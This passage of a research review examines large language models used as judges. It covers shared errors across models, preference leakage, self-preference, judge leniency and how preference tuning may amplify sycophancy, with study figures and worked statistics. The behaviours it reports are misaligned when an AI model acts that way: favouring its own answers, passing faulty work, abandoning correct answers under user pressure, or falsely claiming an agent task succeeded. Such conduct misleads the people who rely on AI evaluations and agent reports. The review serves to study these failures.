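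Many of these errors are open to dispute. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The judges also mostly marked lower than people did, so shared errors can make judges too strict as well as too lenient. For the learner essays, 36.3% of the human marks were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the marks from Jev or any of the three language models.

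### What else can make models err together

These studies leave little doubt that models' errors coincide far more often than independent errors would. The common explanation is that the models learned from the same text. If this is right, a judge trained on different text should catch more errors. But several other causes would produce the same statistics, and such a judge would not help with some of them.

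Kim and colleagues compared agreement with a random choice among the wrong options, but models choose some wrong options far more often than others. If 75% of the models that err choose one wrong option, and 15% and 10% choose the other two, two models that err independently will agree about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), which matches the average agreement on HELM. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this uneven pattern with 189 models and 31,554 questions. They also found that how often models choose a given wrong option depends on their ability, so two equally able models tend to choose the same one. A popular myth in the training text could make an option tempting, but so could a question writer skilled at inventing plausible mistakes. Giving the same questions to people who lack the relevant knowledge would help distinguish these causes.

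A preference for a particular letter can also produce matching answers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors depended on the letter of the correct answer rather than on the question. It came largely from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

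Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on graduate-level science questions, accounting for the models' preferences for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected from their letter preferences. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 (10 of 15) and weaker for Claude Opus 4.7 (6 of 12, p = 0.07). Letter preference therefore doesn't explain all of the agreement, although these samples are tiny and Ding notes that some questions may have wrong answer keys.

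When a question's answer key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer is counted as making the same mistake. This inflates agreement most among strong models, so a few wrong keys can make it seem that better models share more errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions. Two strong models give the true answers to those 4 and both miss 4 other questions, where each chooses at random among three wrong options. They will agree, on average, on 67% of the 8 questions marked wrong. Two weaker models that also give the true answers to those 4, but both miss 36 others in the same way, will agree on only 40% of their 40.

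Four in a hundred is a realistic rate of faulty answer keys. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the key. They flagged 874 of 19,164 questions from seven benchmarks, and 81% of these had a wrong key or no single best answer. But the 81% figure comes from GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' assessments of each key. If the strong models shared a false belief, this method would count a correct key as wrong.

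In at least one study, wrong reference answers were not the main cause of shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. Their audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing these changed the models' average error on a question by only about 5%. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After this common tendency was removed, the errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. The questions weren't multiple choice, so neither option letters nor tempting wrong options can explain this correlation. Shared knowledge or misleading features of the questions could explain it, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

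Hard or unpredictable questions make models' errors coincide even when the models share no belief. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers (2026)* reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between models' successes on the same questions and uses them to support a measure of difficulty. These correlations are as high as those Kohli interprets as a lack of independence.

Kohli tried to account for difficulty, using disagreement among the human labellers as the measure. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from each item's human answers, which gave 5.8 effective votes on the main set. This implies a correlation of about 0.08, all of it from some items being more ambiguous than others, since the simulated people were otherwise independent. Ambiguity to people would explain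 about a fifth of the judges' correlation of 0.391. But an item can be clear to people and confusing to models, so these results do not rule out difficulty as an explanation for the rest.

Forecasting is an extreme example. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar tuning and similar architecture as possible reasons. But much of the correlation may come from the events themselves. If three forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 70 points in the same direction, even if 30% was the best possible forecast.

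Judges may read the task differently from the human raters, either by applying a criterion more literally or by lacking a convention that the raters knew. In Kohli's main set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on about half of these, most of them saw a contradiction where people did not. The judges may have had a stricter idea of what counts as a contradiction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* proposes testing why judges gave essays low marks by showing the judges sample essays for each level, or by giving untrained people the same instructions as the judges. If people without the samples also marked too low, the instructions would be at fault.

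Goel and colleagues found that the errors of 130 models grew more alike as the models became more capable, and that this trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Question difficulty had only a slight effect. These results suggest that later training, and not just pre-training text, may contribute to shared errors. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of models coming from the same company, but either cause could explain it, because a company's models usually share both their pre-training text and their tuning methods.

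If preference tuning made every judge reluctant to reject an answer, the judges would all accept the same faulty answers, and their errors would correlate even if each judge had noticed the faults. Researchers who look only at verdicts therefore can't tell whether the judges missed the faults or withheld criticism. The leaderboard data avoid this problem because the models there answer questions themselves instead of judging answers.

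### Shared errors in law, medicine and other specialist subjects

Most of this evidence comes from general exam questions, everyday sentences and chatbot replies. The clearest figures from a professional field are in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper concludes that the models share misconceptions. This is plausible, since a rule from another country's law could easily mislead all of them, but the paper does not test whether the models would state the same false rule without seeing the answer options.

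The paper also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infers that the group "knows" the answer even when the majority is wrong. This is weak evidence, at least if the questions have four options, because at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time.

For clinical questions, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models (2026)* describes "synchronized failure", in which all three models in a group give the same wrong answer. Many of the groups' high-risk errors were of this kind, so a clinician who took agreement as a sign of safety would have missed them.

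*The Digital Afterlife of Empires (2026)* tested four models on whether each of 300 writing systems has certain features, a subject few people know well. On 172 of 3,000 items, all four models gave the same answer and it differed from the reference. The questions were yes-or-no, so models that are all wrong on an item necessarily agree. The important measure is how often they are wrong together, and whether this is more often than their individual error rates would predict.

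Research on medical judges still borrows its figures from general benchmarks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework (2026)* estimates that if three judges each erred 15% of the time, their majority would be wrong about 6% of the time if their errors were independent and 11.4% if their errors correlated at 0.6. The review bases that 0.6 on the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found, but their figure is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both err, while the correlation describes how often they fail on the same questions. In the 100-question example, the judge and the model share 9 of 15 wrong answers, which is 60%, but their errors correlate at only 0.36. At that correlation, the review's method would give the panel an error rate of about 9%.

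## Experiments that train a model on the judge's own data

Leaderboard data show which errors models share, but researchers need experiments to test whether changing what two models have in common also changes the judging. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested one kind of overlap by training small models on a judge's answers and then having that judge compare the small models' work. The judge usually favoured the models trained on its own answers. Preference leakage is this inflation of scores for a model trained on text from the judge or from a related model.

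The problem arises in practice because developers often use the strongest available model both to write training data and to grade the models trained on it. Li and colleagues found models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, in the rankings of three benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge.

### How the experiment works

Li and colleagues used three models as generators and later as judges: GPT-4o (November 2024 version), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They call each tuned copy a student of its generator. They started from versions that had only been pre-trained, because a version tuned by its developer might already have learned from another model's text.

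Two students of different generators then answered the same questions, and both generators judged which answer was better. The questions came from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 easier ones. Both judges read the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students should affect both judges' verdicts in the same direction. The preference leakage score measures how far the judges diverge, each towards its own student:

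score = ½ × [(W_AA − M_A) / M_A + (W_BB − M_B) / M_B]

W_AA is the share of comparisons that judge A awards to student A, and W_BB is the share that judge B awards to student B. M_A is student A's average share across the two judges, and M_B is student B's.

Suppose judge A gives student A 60% and student B 40%, while judge B gives them 45% and 55%. Student A averages 52.5%, and its own judge's figure is 7.5 points higher, an excess of 14.3%. Student B averages 47.5%, and its own judge's figure is also 7.5 points higher, an excess of 15.8%. The score is the mean of the two excesses, about 15%.

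When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap between the two judges' figures for one student, here 60 − 45 = 15 points. The same gap gives a higher score when one student is much stronger, for example about 23% if that student wins 80% of the comparisons on average.

| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
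|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The large scores are well beyond chance, but small differences between them mean little. When Li and colleagues reworded the grading prompt, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

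A positive score doesn't show which judge is biased. In the worked example, if experts also preferred student A's answers 60% of the time, the whole gap would come from judge B. Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its students most, and Llama least, relative to these human verdicts.

A score near zero means only that the two judges gave each student a similar share, not that they are unbiased. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated GPT-4o's student by the same amount, their score would be zero. The measure therefore can't detect a bias that both judges have in common, which is the kind that matters most if models learn from overlapping text.

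### What makes the leakage stronger

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a generator and judge can be related. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning that developers built it by tuning the other or trained it on the other's output. Or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, in which case they usually share an architecture and much of their pre-training text. The table gives the average score on both benchmarks for Mistral students, with GPT and Gemini models as the judges.

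| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiment, a student model wrote the training answers for a new student, and the original judge favoured the new student almost as much as the first. A developer could therefore benefit from preference leakage without using the judge's text directly, and might not know it.

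The low score for the older series is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to differences in architecture and training data, but the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker models. A judge that often guesses will pick each student in closer to half of the comparisons, and this alone lowers the score.

Li and colleagues varied the share of the judge's text in the training data from 10% to 100%. Leakage rose steadily with that share, and they found no safe threshold. Smaller students generally showed more leakage, though the differences were modest. Among Llama 3 students, the average score was 26.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 23.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

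The training method mattered much more. When the students were preference-tuned on the generator's choices between pairs of their own answers, without seeing any text the generator had written, the leakage score was only 5.2%. Showing an untuned student four of the generator's answers as examples in the prompt produced no leakage (−2.7%). Most of the effect therefore seems to come from learning to write like the judge.

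Other results support this. From a student model's answers, a small classifier could identify which generator had produced the student's training data 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers, so explicit recognition doesn't explain why they favoured them. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style while keeping the meaning. This cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The remaining effect could come from traces of style that survived the rewriting, or from a preference for the content.

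The bias was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming, where many different answers can be good. It was also weaker when the judges' explanations concerned completeness than when they concerned fairness. This is only partly reassuring for expert fields, because a judge can't check even a definite answer, such as a drug dose, unless it knows the correct one. It may then rely on style, as it does with an essay. Sorting the questions by whether the judge could answer them would have tested this.

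A higher score from a related judge can also reflect real improvement. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay on search systems, notes that building a judge's signal into a system often improves its results by human standards too. But it warns that once most developers have done this, the leaderboard increasingly measures how closely each system resembles the judge.

### Self-preference and familiar text

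Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. One proposed cause is familiarity. A language model can assign a probability to each successive word of a text, and it assigns higher probabilities to text that resembles its own writing. If a judge rates predictable text more highly, it will overrate its own answers and probably those of models trained on its output and related models.

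Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four model families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families. The obvious measure of bias, how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others do, mostly reflected the quality of the answers. By this measure, Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, had a bias of 16 points, and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, had none.

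Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. All four families received more support from their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect.

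The judges gave each word or word fragment a typical probability of about 50% in text from their own family and 25% in text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the effect, because something else could make a text both easier to predict and better rated. A proper test would require changing how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

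Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they removed the prose altogether. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, they had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rate their own and one another's selections. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, but this preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Each model had a recognisable pattern of choices, so the judges could have favoured their own taste, but they did not do so when there was no writing style to go with it. This fits the evidence that leakage depends on style, although choosing story elements is very different from giving medical advice.

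On average, the judge scored selections labelled as its own about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than selections labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. An evaluator can avoid this effect by not telling the judge who made the selection.

### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong judge may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions whose answers could be checked. They looked at pairs in which only one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer in 86% of pairs.

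Both figures can be true because the judge was seldom wrong. Suppose its own answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, and it chooses that answer in all 960. If it also chooses its own answer in 34 of the other 40 pairs, it is right in 97% of the cases where it chooses its own answer, but it rejects only 6 of its 40 wrong answers.

Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that gets a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much the judge's preference for the wrong answer changed. The table shows some of their results.

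| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chatbot requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

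Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Most of what earlier studies counted as self-preference was therefore a general failure to recognise the better answer, as in the finance study, where judges graded poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. The control doesn't show whether a judge accepted the other model's mistake because it would have given the same wrong answer or because it had no answer at all.

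Some self-preference remains, especially in the larger Qwen models and on general-knowledge questions. Roytburg and colleagues got similar though less precise results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Since the conclusion was the same, the extra votes probably came from how the judge had written its answer.

For open-ended questions, researchers have to use ratings to control for answer quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and estimated how much each judge's scores exceeded what those ratings predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The excess was typically about 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a difference that small could change a ranking.

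All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was low (0.28 on average, where 1 is perfect), as can happen when most scores are high. Adjusting for imprecise ratings can't remove all the real differences in quality. The remaining differences would look like self-preference in the strongest models, where Spiliopoulou and colleagues found it. However, they got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with scores from models outside the judge's family, which makes this explanation less likely.

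### Self-preference in medical grading

The closest test to a specialist field is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which twelve judges applied the HealthBench criteria to one another's answers. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority verdict of five models from different companies and subtracted that judge's general leniency or strictness. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points and the small Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. Gemma 3 4B also overrated the two larger Gemma models, by 8.5 and 5.8 points. The Llama judges showed no clear preference for themselves or each other.

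The quality confound also applies to GPT-5's preference for its own answers. If GPT-5 knew more medicine than the panel, it could have produced the same result by crediting its answers for sound points that the panel missed. Greater medical knowledge can't plausibly explain Gemma 3 4B's preference for its own answers. The bias was generally stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, which is consistent with the greater leakage on subjective questions. Physicians' verdicts on the same answers would show how much of the extra credit GPT-5 gave itself was deserved.

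Pombal and colleagues' evidence is stronger in programming, where running the code shows whether it works. Among programs that failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say its own had passed as to say this of programs from unrelated models. When the programs were grouped by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. The cause may well be a shared error, in which the model misunderstands a problem in the same way when writing a program and when judging it.

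### The missing pre-training experiment

None of these experiments shows whether a judge accepts a false medical or legal claim because it and the evaluated model learned the claim from the same text. Tuning a student model on 30,000 general answers mostly changes how it writes, while most factual knowledge comes from pre-training. Comparisons within a model family don't separate the effects of pre-training from those of tuning. In the leaderboard data, coming from the same company added only a few points of agreement. In the study with dietitians and psychologists, both answers in each pair came from the judge's own company, so any family preference would have largely cancelled out.

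In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after their developers tuned them. The researchers measured self-preference as the share of comparisons a judge awarded to its own answers minus the share that a panel of three other models awarded to those answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 25.6 percentage points after pre-training alone and 0.2 after tuning. They conclude that self-preference already exists after pre-training.

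Guessing can also make a model appear to favor its own answers. If a weak model's answers should win 25% of comparisons and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 25 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B had one of the largest differences in the study, 41.7 points, but in the control by Roytburg and colleagues it chose the worse answer about half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's. Some of the apparent bias in untuned models is therefore probably due to poor judging.

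In another experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations. Llama then favoured itself by only 2.1 points and Qwen by only 1.1. They suggest that the remaining bias may come from pre-training, but they did not test this by varying the pre-training text. Less self-preference doesn't make a judge more accurate, because two models that learn from the same conversations may judge each other more fairly while both accept the same falsehoods.

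*Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) varied the pre-training text and found that small language models made less similar errors when they were pre-trained on different datasets than on the same one. But combining models with different pre-training was not significantly more accurate than combining models with the same pre-training. The study tested the models on classifying texts, not on judging answers or on tasks from a specialist field.

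No published experiment seems to have varied how much pre-training data a judge shares with the model it evaluates in an expert field. Outside researchers can't do this with commercial models, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Spiliopoulou and colleagues say they could not test one of their explanations for this reason. Pombal and colleagues say that most models are probably somewhat related through similar training data, and that there is no agreed way to measure how closely.

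A small open model would be enough for a first test. Researchers could train three copies on text that was identical except for passages about certain dietary rules. One copy would be trained on an outdated version of the rules, another on the current version, and the third on neither. After the same tuning, all three would judge diet plans from a model also trained on the outdated rules, and dietitians would supply the correct verdicts. If shared text causes the failures, the copy trained on the outdated rules should accept the faulty plans much more often than the copy trained on neither version. If missing knowledge is enough to explain the failures, those two copies should accept the plans about equally often. The plans should also contain some unrelated faults, to check that the three copies were otherwise equally good judges.

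## Experiments on whether judges hold back criticism

A judge that has learned the correct dietary rules could still pass a faulty diet plan if it detects the fault but does not report it. Studies of leniency count how often judges pass faulty work. To find out why they pass it, researchers have compared models before and after preference tuning, removed the user from the task, and searched judges' internal states for criticism missing from their verdicts.

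### How often judges accept faulty work

The clearest measurement is in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which used 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Language models wrote feedback to help the students find their mistakes, and human experts marked the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the same feedback. Most of them accepted over 96% of the valid items but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones.

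Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so percent agreement is misleading here too. Suppose 75 of 1,000 items are invalid. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid items and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid ones would agree with the experts on 907 items, while accepting 56 of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. It would agree with the experts on only 815 of the same 1,000 items, so a developer who chose by agreement would pick the more lenient judge.

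Gemini's higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that it was better at detecting faults. A standard model from psychology, signal detection, separates ability from strictness. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of each item's quality and accepts everything above some threshold. If the impressions of valid and invalid items follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

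d′ = z(true positive rate) + z(true negative rate)

where z converts a share into standard deviations. The distance is 1.08 for the judge with rates of 96% and 25%, and 1.07 for Gemini. On this model they are equally able to tell good feedback from bad, and Gemini simply sets a higher bar. Neither is very able, since a judge at this level with a threshold halfway between the curves would still get about 30% of both kinds of item wrong. The low true negative rates therefore suggest two problems, weak detection and a low bar for acceptance.

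Jain and colleagues call this leniency "agreeableness", but acceptance rates can't show why the judges accepted invalid items. About a fifth of those items referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. A judge could have checked these by reading the program, so reporting their rejection rate separately would help to show how much of the leniency came from careless checking.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models and two text-matching programs mark short trivia answers against reference answers, a task on which human graders agreed almost perfectly. The weaker judges accepted about as many correct answers as the stronger ones but rejected far fewer wrong ones. Thakur and colleagues describe a general tendency towards leniency, but the judges closest to the human graders more often erred by rejecting correct answers.

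*OSReward* (2026) found a similar tendency in judges of AI agents that operate a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall and about two to one among the strongest judges, though a few judges, including GPT-5.2, were strict. The judges relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they missed failed runs in which the agent claimed success. Their leniency looks more like misplaced trust in the agent than reluctance to criticise.

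These ratios are hard to compare between studies because they depend on how much of the work is faulty. The judge with rates of 96% and 25% makes 1.5 wrong acceptances for each wrong rejection on the programming feedback, but would make about 19 if half the items were faulty.

### How preference tuning could make a judge lenient

In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which replies raters prefer. They then tune the language model towards replies with a high predicted reward, while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to a model whose user states a false belief. The ideal result of the tuning is

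π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where π_base(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x before tuning, r is the reward, β is the strength of the tuning and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If each reply either endorses or corrects the false belief, the share of endorsing replies changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is that share before tuning, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over endorsing and correcting replies. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose that every endorsing reply earns a reward of 1, every correcting reply earns 0, and β is 1. A model that endorsed the belief 20% of the time will do so 40% of the time after tuning, but one that endorsed it 1% of the time will rise only to 2.7%. Tuning has the largest effect where the model was undecided.

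When the tuning is weak, the condition depends only on whether endorsing replies earn a higher reward on average. When the tuning is strong, a few endorsing replies with very high rewards can satisfy the condition even if the average reward for endorsing replies is lower.

Further theorems relate the reward to raters' preferences using the Bradley–Terry model, in which each reply has a hidden score and the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends on the difference between their scores. If this model describes the raters correctly, endorsing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of preferring the endorsing reply is positive. A majority preference for endorsement isn't enough. If raters prefer the endorsing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the log-odds are about 0.41 for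 each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. The average across all ten pairs is slightly negative, so correcting replies get the higher average reward.

These proofs assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any preferences, and tuning that reaches the exact optimum. They show that tuning amplifies a bias in the ratings, but whether the ratings have that bias has to be tested. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt, they compared 64 replies that endorsed the user's view with 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they sampled many replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory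 predicts.

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. The second reason matters in expert fields, where a lay rater who believes an outdated dietary rule will prefer the answer that repeats it. A model tuned on such ratings could learn the false belief itself, and as a judge it would then have no criticism to hold back.

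The first theorem applies to any behaviour, so it covers approving a faulty answer as well as endorsing a false belief. It implies that preference tuning would make a judge more lenient if approving verdicts earned higher rewards than critical ones. Shapira and colleagues measured rewards for replies to users, not for verdicts on other models' work, so this extension to judges is untested.

Preference data only partly support the theory. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to rate how far replies in three public datasets agreed with the user. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right. For false claims about morals or relationships,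 the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries, so the result evidently depends heavily on who does the rating.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a judge's instructions can lead it to reward agreement. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of a model judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with rubrics that de-emphasised them. They had picked values likely to raise the rate, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. A medical rubric that asks for an empathetic tone could therefore make the same judge slightly more lenient.

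### The same models before and after preference tuning

If preference tuning causes sycophancy, a model should become more sycophantic during that stage. Some open developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, usually comes between pre-training and preference tuning.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such models. In one test, the models answered mathematical and medical questions and then faced increasingly forceful rebuttals. The table shows how often they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

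| Model | After pre-training | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Two further tests examined whether models agreed with users' opinions and whether they validated users seeking advice. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because the models were already sycophantic after supervised tuning.

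This is good evidence against the simplest version of the tuning explanation, at least for small open models. But it doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause, because supervised tuning examples may come from other models that developers had already preference-tuned. The result also depends on the test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference tuning, whereas Yang and colleagues found increases of 2 to 4 points for the same model. It attributes most of the rise to training pairs in which both replies came from other models. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred replies was relative to the one that wrote the rejected replies, the more sycophantic the tuned model became. Preference tuning can therefore make a model more sycophantic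 even when no lay rater has rewarded sycophancy.

Part of the disagreement may arise because "sycophancy" covers behaviours with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In some trials, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" with the question. After pre-training alone, every model shifted its answers towards such claims, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. In other trials, the user objected after the model had answered. When the user gave no reason or alternative, models with only pre-training mostly kept their answers, but all later versions changed theirs more often, including those with only supervised tuning.

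Grading is more like the first kind of trial, because the answer being graded is a claim in the prompt and nobody objects to the judge's verdict. If the comparison holds, some of a judge's deference to what it reads comes from pre-training, and changing the preference data would not remove that part.

A direct test would give one model the same grading task before and after preference tuning. The version with only pre-training is a poor baseline, at least for smaller models. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that such versions of models with 8 and 12 billion parameters could not apply a rubric at all. A fairer comparison would start from the version after supervised tuning, which can follow grading instructions. No published study seems to have made that comparison with faults that experts had verified.

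### A judge with no user to please

Kim and Khashabi compared conversation with judging and showed how much a user's presence affects whether models keep their answers. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, some medical, and then saw a conflicting answer with another model's full reasoning. They saw it either as a user's follow-up or beside their original answer with an instruction to pick the more accurate one. The table shows how often five of the models gave up a correct answer.

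| Model | User's follow-up | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |

Kim and Khashabi found that all of the eight models except GPT-4o mini gave in more often when a user argued for the wrong answer than when the competing answers were presented side by side. Even side by side, the models abandoned a correct answer in 13–56% of cases. Plausible reasoning for the wrong answer can explain those errors more easily than a wish to please the user can.

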